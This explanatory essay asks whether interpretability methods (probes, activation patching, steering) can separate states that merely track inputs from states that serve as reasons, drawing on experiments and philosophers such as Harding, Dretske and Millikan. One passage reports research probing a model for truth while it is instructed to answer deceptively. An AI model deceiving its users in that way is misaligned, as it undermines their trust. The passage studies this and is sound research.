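# Whether interpretability can tell representations that track inputs from representations that serve as reasons

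## Tracking an input and serving as a reason

Interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what neural networks do by examining the numbers inside them. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many activations rise and fall with recognisable features of the input, such as a word's part of speech, the number of objects in a picture, or the truth of a statement. It is a much stronger claim that the network answers as it does because of the feature, in the way that a doctor diagnoses measles because of a rash. A thermometer on a courtroom wall tracks the temperature but has no bearing on the verdict, and some of a network's internal states may similarly track a feature without having any bearing on the output.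 Whether the available methods can tell such states from ones that serve as reasons for the output is partly a question for experiment and partly one for philosophy, which has older accounts of what it takes for a state to mean something and what it takes to act for a reason.

The usual first test is to predict a feature from the activations and check the prediction against the facts. Success does not show that the feature serves as a reason for the network's answer, because the prediction can be right when the answer is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to produce one of roughly fifty candidate values. For the trials where the model answered incorrectly, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct value from the final-layer activations. In one condition the classifier was right 73.9% of the time,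 37 times the chance rate. The activations still carried the correct value, but that value did not decide the output. It may have had no influence, or some influence that a stronger signal outweighed, and the classifier's accuracy would be the same in either case.

### Vehicles and contents

Most current language models share one architecture, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. That running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

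h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention term brings in information from other token positions and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already present at this one. Since layers add to the vector, information can linger in it after the last computation that needed it has run. This is one way for a state to track an input idly.

In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activations. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows them in defining a representation as an internal state whose role is to carry information about something and to guide behaviour with that information. Every representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state itself, and a content, which is what the state stands for. On a map, the vehicle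 is the printed lines and the content is the territory. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space (the space whose axes are the entries of the activation vector), and the content might be that the text is in French. Interpretability researchers favour the word "feature", which they use for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, collects passages that use "feature" first for parts of the network and then for the whiskers and furry legs of a cat. The distinction matters because an experiment can identify a vehicle without establishing its content.

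A state with content can also be wrong. If a state stands for French and becomes active on a page of Catalan, it misrepresents the page as French.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe computes Wh + b, a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant, and training fits W and b to labeled examples. If the probe then does well on new examples, the feature is decodable. Barez and colleagues list several ways a high score can mislead. The probe may have learned another property that correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. A probe with enough capacity can also exploit noise. Researchers guard against this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the original probe's. Such baselines can't show whether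 the network uses the feature, though, because the probe sits outside the network and later layers may never use the information the probe extracts.

To learn about use, researchers intervene: they change an internal state during a run and watch the output. They can erase a feature by removing from h whatever lies along the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

or they can add a vector, h′ = h + αv, where v is typically the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs and α sets the strength. They can also swap states between runs, a technique with the name activation patching. The network processes one input, the researchers save part of its internal state, and they insert that part at the same layer while the network processes a second input. If the output for the second input shifts towards the output for the first, the transplanted state made a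 difference.

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may use the information even if an intervention leaves the output unchanged, because another copy of the information, or another route to the same answer, can take over. A positive result is also ambiguous, since an added vector can disturb several things at once and produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that nobody had considered.

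### Covariation, causal use and functioning as a reason

These methods bear on three different things that a state may do. The first is to covary with a feature, meaning that a reliable statistical or causal link connects them, as smoke covaries with fire and a thermometer's reading with the temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing something were just a matter of carrying information about it, probes would bear directly on what a model represents. But covariation is common, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Use and usability* that it is not enough to settle what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a bit of surface texture, so covariation alone can't determine which of these the cell represents. Covariation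 also can't account for error. A person wearing glasses that flip the incoming image will reach left for something on the right, and so seems to misrepresent where it is. Yet this person's visual states depend on the scene as tightly as anyone else's, so measuring the information they carry would not reveal the error.

A state has a causal use when it affects the output through the network's own later computation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that neither covariation nor causal use reliably indicates the other. They trained a twelve-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, to count black shapes on a grid. They then took one image with two shapes and another with only one of those shapes. When they moved the middle-layer state of the shared shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape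 run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although the probes could recover the count from such states only poorly. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but moving the states did not change the answer. The network is small and the images artificial, and in images with more shapes the swap often shifted the answer only part of the way to the full count. Even so, ranking the layers by probe accuracy would have led a researcher to look for the mechanism in the wrong layers.

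Something similar happens inside a single layer of a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe for truth to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of component directions, and ranked the components both by how closely each lines up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. The two top-100 lists shared twelve components, a small minority but far more than the 0.61 expected by chance. Removing components that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing components that appeared only on the probe's list flipped 6%, though it markedly changed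 the probe's own reading. Removing random components flipped 1%.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes a wider gap between what models encode and what they use. Several models had similar representations of whether an answer was correct, but removing the shared information flipped only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models got right. Redundant copies of the information may partly explain why the effect was so small. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must rely on whatever a probe can find.

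A state serves as a reason when its content counts in favour of the output and the state influences the system because of that content, which is more than causal use requires. In a sample of 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way by removing the shared components, and the answers became no more accurate. The researchers could control which word came out, but that does not by itself show that the components had supported the answer as evidence supports a belief.

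### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

"Reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes kinds of reason by the question each answers, and one of its examples, slightly extended, shows the difference. A woman hoovers her house at seven in the morning. The house needs hoovering today and she will have no time later. Those facts favour hoovering now, so they are normative reasons. She may know them and still be hoovering only because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The annoyance is then her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts. Suppose she also went to bed early and woke at six. This helps explain why she is hoovering at seven, but it neither favours hoovering nor figures in her thinking, so it is merely an explanatory reason.

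Interpretability researchers will recognise the structure of this case. If asked what speaks for hoovering early, the woman can cite both her lack of time and the neighbour. Both considerations are decodable, so to speak, but she acts on only one. Donald Davidson used such cases in the 1960s to argue that the reason someone acts on differs from the other reasons they have because it causes the action. He added that it must cause the action in the right way. If the thought of her crowded afternoon makes the woman so nervous that her elbow knocks the switch, a consideration in favour of hoovering has caused the hoover to start, but she has not started it for that reason.

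Motivating reasons can also be false. If her afternoon is free, lack of time does not favour hoovering at seven, though she may still act on that consideration. The fact that she believes she will be busy then explains her action. Some philosophers refuse to call a false consideration a reason and call it an "apparent reason" instead. Similarly, the content of a network's state can count in favour of an output even when it is false, in the sense that it would support the output if it were true.

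A causal account of a network's output supplies many explanatory reasons, since every weight that contributed is part of the explanation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether explanations of AI systems should be modelled on explanatory reasons or on motivating ones. The choice matters because interventions are well suited to finding what explains an output, but it is far less obvious that they can find a motivating reason, a consideration in light of which the network produced it.

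### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows the gaps. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.9. Its hidden units copy them, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and its output is y = 2h1. In this example, x1 is a loan applicant's income, x2 is the applicant's rent and y is a recommended credit limit, all measured relative to the average.

A probe with access to both units can decode x2 perfectly by putting all its weight on h2. Erasing h2 doesn't change y, because h2 has no path to the output, so rent is fully decodable here but has no causal use.

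If the probe is given only h1, its best linear estimate of the rent is 0.9 × h1, which correlates with the true rent at 0.9 and accounts for 81% of its variance. Raising h1 by 1 raises y by 2, so the network uses h1. A researcher who had trained only the rent probe might label h1 "rent", run this intervention, and report that the network gives more credit to people with high rents. A colleague with an income probe would run the same intervention, get the same result, and report that the network rewards high incomes. The income probe's correlation is higher, at 1.0 against 0.9, but that helps only a researcher who thought to test income, and real activations are seldom such clean copies of an input.

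Erasing more thoroughly can make the result more misleading. After h2 is removed, a new probe can still decode rent from h1 at 0.9. One standard procedure keeps fitting probes and removing what they find until nothing can be decoded. In this network, its next step deletes h1. Every applicant then receives y = 0, which wrongly suggests that the network relied on rent. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose the network also has a third unit, h3 = x1, and its output is twice the larger of h1 and h3. Setting h1 to zero then changes nothing for an applicant with above-average income, even though h1 feeds directly into the calculation.

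Suppose everyone agrees that h1 tracks income. Most lenders would say that income supports a higher credit limit, since people who earn more can usually repay more. But if we replaced income with the applicant's alphabetical position, and rent with anything that correlates with that position at 0.9, the probe would still be perfect, h2 would still be idle and the slope would still be 2. Alphabetical position doesn't support a higher limit, so the measurements don't capture whatever makes income a normative reason here. We also can't tell from the equation y = 2h1 whether the limit goes up because income supports it or simply because the weight happens to be 2.

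There are four views of what distinguishes serving as a reason from tracking an input. The first appeals to causal use and holds that a state represents a feature when the system uses the information the state carries to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this criterion, which comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The second, which goes back to Fred Dretske, appeals to what a state came to indicate during learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects such appeals to a state's function with the old difficulty of explaining error. The third, held by followers of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, is that a reason requires inference. Paul Boghossian adds a related condition, that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) apply to language models in *How LLMs Might Think*.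 The fourth is that an interpreter ascribes reasons by making the best sense of the system as a whole, a programme that Chalmers (2025) traces to Davidson and David Lewis in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The views disagree about whether an intervention shows what a state represents, whether any internal state works as a premise, whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it acts on, and where the comparison with human minds holds.

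## The view that causal use marks the difference

According to the first view, a representation differs from a state that merely correlates with something because the rest of the system uses it. The view extends naturally to reasons, so that a consideration is one of the network's reasons for an output if a state that represents it helps to produce that output. Davidson lends this extension some support by arguing that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action.

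The view appeals largely because researchers posit representations to explain behaviour, and a state that never affects behaviour can't explain any. Claims about use can also be tested directly, since anyone with access to the activations can change a state and run the network again. Observation alone can't settle these claims, even when the method is refined. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model. The probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two scores share no common scale, so they don't show that the speaker matters more to the model. Their alternative works in the opposite direction, reconstructing the activations from a list of features, then dropping each feature in turn and recording how much worse the reconstruction gets. This makes the features comparable and allows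 for correlations between them, but, as the researchers point out, it still can't show what part a feature plays in the model's computation.

Defenders of the view require more than causal influence. Nearly every activation between input and output has some effect, and the philosopher William Ramsey has complained that a theory on which all of them are representations is "utterly vacuous". *Representation in large language models* answers with the example of someone who mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. That person is using the map, and the map carries information about the streets, but the information plays no part in the mopping. Someone who uses it as a map chooses turns based on what it shows. The relevant kind of use is therefore one in which changing the state changes the behaviour in a way that fits the state's supposed content, as redrawing a street on the map should change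 where the traveller turns.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into tests. Harding cuts a network at some layer. The part before the cut turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the part after it turns h(s) into an output. The network has a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Z is a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech. The activations represent Z if they meet three criteria:

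- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about Z on a particular input.

The test for information is a probe. The mutual information between the property and the activations is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If nouns and verbs are equally common, for instance, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

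Use is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the information. Harding lets probes stand in for them. The researcher considers every successful probe g that is a plausible proxy for the later layers, perhaps only linear probes if those layers seem to read linearly. An intervention a removes information about Z if it makes all these probes less certain:

H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))

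It must also leave the rest of the information alone. For every other property Y, the probes' predictions before and after should be almost the same,

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the system was using the information.

The phrase "in an expected way" excludes many effects an intervention could have. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. An intervention that removes the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its score may fall, but it still favors the singular verb, so the intervention has evidently damaged something else.

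The two-unit credit network can meet these conditions if a researcher classes each applicant's income and rent as high or low and examines both hidden units together. Setting h2 to zero makes the rent probe uncertain and leaves the income probe unchanged, and setting h1 to zero does the reverse. Only setting h1 to zero affects the credit limit, so by this test the network uses income and not rent. But if the researcher examines h1 alone, any change that affects one probe affects the other, since both read the same number. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which property the state represents.

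### Why error must be possible

Representations are supposed to explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation needs a state that stands for "verb" and is wrong about this word. If the state stood for everything that activated it, its content would be something like "a verb, or a noun that looks like one". The state would then be accurate on "waltzes", and the researcher's explanation would fail.

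Being wrong about a property is also different from carrying no information about it. A network whose activations held nothing about parts of speech would have no state to misclassify the word. To show that a state is actually in error, Harding proposes an intervention that moves the probes towards the true label, p_Z:

D(p_Z ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D(p_Z ‖ g_Z(h))

Again, the intervention must not change other properties. If the output improves in an expected way, the original state misrepresented the input. In the example, BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical should increase after the researcher corrects the state from "verb" to "noun".

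Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. They are also ideals that no experiment can fully meet, because none can try every plausible probe or check every other property. Evidence for use therefore comes in degrees. For example, repeatedly fitting linear probes and erasing what they find removes much of the information about a property, but includes no safeguard against damaging information about other properties.

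Philosophers who agree that use matters disagree about whether it must be successful. Harding tests for a drop in performance, whereas *Representation in large language models* requires only robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. On the second account, a traveller who always holds the map upside down, and so reliably gets lost, is still using a representation of the city. By Harding's test, the traveller might do no worse without the map, which would suggest that the traveller had not been using it.

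### The Othello network

An early experiment shows what evidence of use can look like. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The training data contained only sequences of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

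The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the researchers applied them to an untrained network.

Li and colleagues edited this board to find out whether the network used it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 test positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06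 and 2.59. The impossible boards are stronger evidence, because the network can't have memorised what follows them. The predictions also fitted the whole altered board, which would be unlikely if the edit had disturbed many other squares.

A later paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reports that the network's encoding of the board is linear after all if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than "black", "white" and "empty", and that adding simple vectors is enough to control the moves. A researcher who had tried only linear probes and only the colours of the discs would have concluded that the network hardly represented the board. Harding's information test therefore depends on choosing good labels as well as good probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found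 that seven language models of different designs also learn the board layout, so the result is not limited to one network.

### Transformers trained on brackets

The Othello network used the feature that the probes recovered. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task with several decodable features and found that the features' effects differ sharply.

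The task is to continue strings of balanced brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ), which computer scientists call a Dyck language. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, which in the example runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. A program can compute all three exactly, so the researchers knew what there was to find. A network needs only the top of the stack to tell which type of bracket may close next.

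The networks were transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. An attention head sets how much each position draws on every earlier one. The basic version of the task had 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and four harder versions had up to 40 types nested up to 18 deep. Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Networks scored between 98.2% and 100% on the basic version and above 99.8% on the harder ones.

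The researchers trained probes for depth and distance on the residual stream after the second layer. In the basic network, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, and the distance probe's correlated with the true distance at 0.35. The distance probe was so poorly calibrated that always guessing the average would have given a smaller squared error, so distance is decodable only in a weak sense. Depth is a better test case, particularly in the harder networks, where the probe accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. The top of the stack required no trained probe, because at each closing bracket the second layer's head placed at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. An even spread would have given that bracket about 1.3%.

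Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each feature. For depth and distance, they removed the probe's directions from the residual stream and compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. For the top of the stack, they masked the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner, so that no information could pass along it, and compared the result with masking a random link.

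| Intervention | Networks | Change in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the link to the matching bracket | Harder | −0.967 |
| Mask a random link | Harder | −0.014 |
| Erase the depth direction | Harder | 0 |
| Erase 2 distance directions | Basic | 0.000 |
| Erase 2 random directions | Basic | −0.197 |
| Erase 8 distance directions | Basic | −0.015 |
| Erase 8 random directions | Basic | −0.485 |

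In the largest drop, masking the link left accuracy at about 4.6% with 20 types of bracket, 3.3% with 30, and between 2.2% and 2.7% with 40. Guessing among the types at random would give 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%. The networks performed almost exactly as if they no longer had information about which type of bracket to match, which is the sort of expected failure that Harding's test requires.

Surprisingly, erasing two random directions did far more damage than erasing the two that best encode distance. The distance directions seem to lie in a part of the residual stream that matters less than average at that point. Erasing 16 distance directions did cause harm, averaging 0.316 with wide variation, but erasing 16 random ones caused about twice as much, at 0.625.

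The researchers used activation patching to find where the network retrieves the matching bracket. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network made a mistake, then restored states from the original run one at a time. At the closing bracket's position, restoring the state before the second layer's attention never corrected the answer, and restoring it afterwards always did. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score afterwards was inevitable, because everything after that point is a fixed calculation on the restored state. The failure beforehand is the evidence that the information arrives during the second attention step.

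#### A complication

A further experiment in the study's appendix suggests that the networks do use their encodings of depth and distance. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and computes both from the residual stream. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead of from the residual stream, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Keeping only those directions was also harmful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to computing the attention but aren't sufficient for it.

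The two results are compatible if it matters where a direction is erased. The probes read the output of the final layer, after attention has run, so erasing a direction there can't affect attention. The same information may have been useful earlier and then remained in the residual stream. However, the researchers don't compare against random directions in the query and key experiment, and random erasures were very damaging elsewhere, so some of the fall in attention may have little to do with depth or distance. Researchers who claim that a network doesn't use a feature need to say, at least, where in the network they looked.

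Retraining the networks from different random starting points supports the same caution. One bracket network performed about as well as the others but did the matching in its first layer. The researchers also trained small transformers to make a verb agree with its subject across intervening phrases. In three of the four, masking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth sent some of the information through the first layer, and its performance collapsed only when the researchers masked both links. Anyone who studied only that network and masked one link would have underestimated how much it depended on attention to the subject.

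The networks are very small, and both tasks depend on finding a single earlier word or symbol. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the contrast may be weaker in tasks that combine several pieces of information.

### Larger language models

Experiments on larger models have found similar, though less dramatic, gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)* reports that probes could recover which category a thing belongs to in all four models studied, with accuracies between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. In two Llama models, changing the relevant directions also fairly strongly affected the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B it often had little effect, even where the probe did reasonably well. *Representation Without Control (2026)* reports a similar pattern for Gemma in a test of the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take different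 risks after realized losses than after paper losses. The relevant condition could be read from the activations, but steering along the direction that encoded it did not control the model's behaviour.

Some of these contrasts shrink under further testing. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on truth and deception, components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped many more answers than components that mattered only to the probe. When the researchers chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was much smaller. The shared components flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only components flipped 8.5%, compared with 1% for random components. Components selected by both their activity and their alignment with the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as those selected by alignment alone. Probes can evidently help researchers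 find the states that a model uses, provided they check the candidates by intervening.

### Right answers that a model fails to give

The view also gives a sensible account of some mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. The prompt assigned a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second. Each assignment was followed by 256 tokens of filler in which the competing word appeared repeatedly, and the prompt then asked for the first key's value. On trials where the model gave the wrong candidate word, a probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time.

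That figure comes from the most favourable of four conditions. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the correct value on 39.0% of such trials. In a harder task, where the prompt gave a single key several values in turn and asked for the first, the rate was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer. All of these rates are well above the chance rate of about 2%, but in the last condition the correct value was usually missing from both the probe's output and the answer.

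The study expresses the gap as a ratio,

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the correct value, Y is the model's choice among the candidates and H is its final internal state. A low η means that the state carries much more information about the correct value than the answer does. The study calls the numerator "used" information, but this is a weaker notion than Harding's, because it measures how closely the answers match the correct values and involves no intervention on the state. The researchers did intervene separately, by copying activations from runs with harmless filler into runs with distracting filler. In three families of models, some late attention layers moved the answer back towards the correct value, while some late MLP layers pushed it away.

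With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens also raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers in 400 trials. This shows that the model can do the task when the evidence is close by. Because each repetition supplies the information again, the result doesn't show that the original evidence was available but unused.

These mistakes differ from the one Harding imagines for "waltzes", where a state is wrong about the word and correcting the state should correct the answer. On most of the failed trials in the most favourable condition, a probe could read the correct value from the model's final state, so the model went wrong in getting from that state to its answer. If causal use is the test, the correct value was not the model's reason for answering "banana", even though a probe could find it.

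### Distractions, biases and bugs

On the most careful version of the view, a state serves as a reason for an output when it carries information about something, the later layers use that information in a way that fits its content, and the state could have been wrong. This excludes the thermometer on the courtroom wall, whose reading plays no part in the verdict. It may not exclude a juror's dislike of the defendant's accent, which may well affect the verdict without counting in its favour.

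*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz 2025) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they fixed the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz reasonably take this as evidence that the direction is more than a passive correlate. But the bridge has no bearing on a question about the model's physical form, and the direction worked as a distraction. A defender of the view could reply that the researchers had forced the direction far outside its usual range, so the result shows little about how the model ordinarily uses it.

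That reply doesn't apply to biases that appear without tampering. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models whether short arguments were valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. Some arguments had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and others had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". An argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true, but the answers of Qwen2.5-32B did. Without reasoning step by step, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It correctly rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 68% of those with true ones. The two gaps averaged about 35 percentage points, but that average fell to about 10 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

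Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the bias to the model's activations, where they found one direction for plausibility and another for validity. The plausibility direction was much more similar to the validity direction than either of two unrelated directions was. Adding it changed models' judgements from "invalid" to "valid". This use fits the content, as the view demands, since making the conclusion seem more plausible makes the model more likely to judge the argument valid. Arguments with true conclusions may be valid more often than others in everyday writing, which would make plausibility weak evidence of validity. But the researchers balanced plausible and implausible conclusions across every form of argument in this dataset, so plausibility was not evidence of validity there.

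A bug can also have a causal use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* identifies an attention head in a small Gemma model that contributes to wrong answers in the task with several values for one key. Removing it raised the correct value's score relative to its main competitor by 0.51 on average. Removing another head, which counteracts the model's preference for recent values, lowered the relative score by 0.32. Both heads affect the answer, and the size of the effect doesn't show which one helps.

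Harding's version of the view can tell them apart, which is a considerable advantage over appealing to causes alone. It counts information as used for a task only if removing it makes performance worse, so it excludes the plausibility bias and the faulty head, whose removal makes performance better. But it has trouble with shortcuts that usually work. Researchers found in 2019 that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on whether the second sentence reused the words of the first. This is often a good guide on ordinary test data, so removing the information would probably lower the score, and the shortcut would meet Harding's criterion. Yet "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" use the same words, and neither follows from the other.

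The result of the test also depends on the task, which Harding stipulates. If the task is to judge validity, plausibility is a bias that makes the network less accurate. But if the task were to predict which arguments people will call valid, plausibility would be good evidence, because people also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Removing it would then make the predictions worse. The network could have the same weights and activations in both cases.

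## The view that learning history marks the difference

We could look at how a network learned its weights instead of stipulating its task, as Harding does. If training strengthened the link between a state and an output because the state rose and fell with income, then there is a good case that the state stands for income, even if it tracks rent nearly as well. The training history might also explain why the output follows from the state, which the credit network's equation could not. The best-known version of this view is in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

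### The disjunction problem

The view responds to a difficulty for the simplest theory of content, on which a state means whatever causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, gives the example of a cat named Graycat that activates someone's internal symbol for dogs. This looks like a mistake, but if a symbol means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or Graycat" and is correct. Any other apparent mistake would widen the meaning in the same way, so no state could ever be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the widened meaning is always a list joined by "or".

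Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem whenever a feature is active on unexpected inputs. If a feature labelled "French" is active on a page of Catalan, they can either count this as an error by the network or relabel the feature "French or Catalan" and count no error. More data about when the feature is active won't show which label is right.

An obvious reply is that a state means only what would cause it under ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without simply choosing those in which the state makes no mistakes. Fodor proposed instead that errors depend on the correct cases and not the other way round. On his account, shrews activate a person's "mouse" symbol only because mice do, whereas mice would still activate it if the person learned to recognise shrews. *Covariance II* questions whether this asymmetry always holds. If shrews simply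 look like mice to people, whatever stops shrews from activating the symbol may stop mice as well.

### How learning turns an indicator into a reason

Dretske starts from indication, a strict form of covariation. A state v indicates a condition i if

P(i | v) = 1

so that, given certain background conditions, i always holds when v occurs. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates this with someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. This person's "cow" state occurs around both animals, so it indicates only "cow or horse". Indication alone leaves no room for error, and Dretske adds learning to make room.

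Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's account with a rat in a cage that has a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. An internal state C already indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on the rat's paws. As the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and repeatedly gets food, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M. Because the food depended on the light, C would not have gained control of M if it had not indicated the light. According to Dretske, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so comes to represent it. C can now also be wrong, since it fails to perform this function if a fault in the rat's eye activates it in the dark.

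Learning can also narrow a state's content. In Rupert's example, the "cow" state sends the person across the barn for a milking stool. Fetching the stool is useful around cows but not around horses, so cows strengthened the link between the state and the fetching. Horses still activate the state, but its function is to indicate cows, so activation by a horse is an error.

Dretske's main aim was to give meaning a role in explaining behaviour. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the glass would break even if her words were nonsense. By contrast, what a person's reasons mean should affect what the person does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's description of the role of reasons as "actually getting us to do what they justify us in doing". Yet the immediate causes of a movement seem similar to the soprano's notes, since the electrical events in the rat's nerves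 would move its paw whatever they meant.

Dretske's solution is to distinguish a triggering cause, which sets off a process, from a structuring cause, which explains why the system is arranged so that the trigger has this effect rather than another. Lockery and Stich describe a thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip and closes a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to wire the thermostat to the door instead of the furnace, perhaps a wish to let the dog out. In the rat, the structuring cause is the fact that C indicated the light. On Dretske's view, a state therefore serves as a reason for an output when learning connected it to that output because of what it indicated.

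### Millikan and Shea on function

Other philosophers base content on other kinds of history. Ruth Millikan defines an item's proper function as the effect that led to the copying of earlier items of its kind, as pumping blood led to the reproduction of hearts. The chapters after *Covariance II* present her example of the dance with which a bee directs others to flowers. The other bees fly in the direction that corresponds to the dance, and this response has helped bees survive because there were flowers there. The dance therefore means that there are flowers in that direction, even if most dances mislead. Dretske's indicators must be reliable during learning, whereas Millikan requires only enough successes to explain why the dance and the response to it persist.

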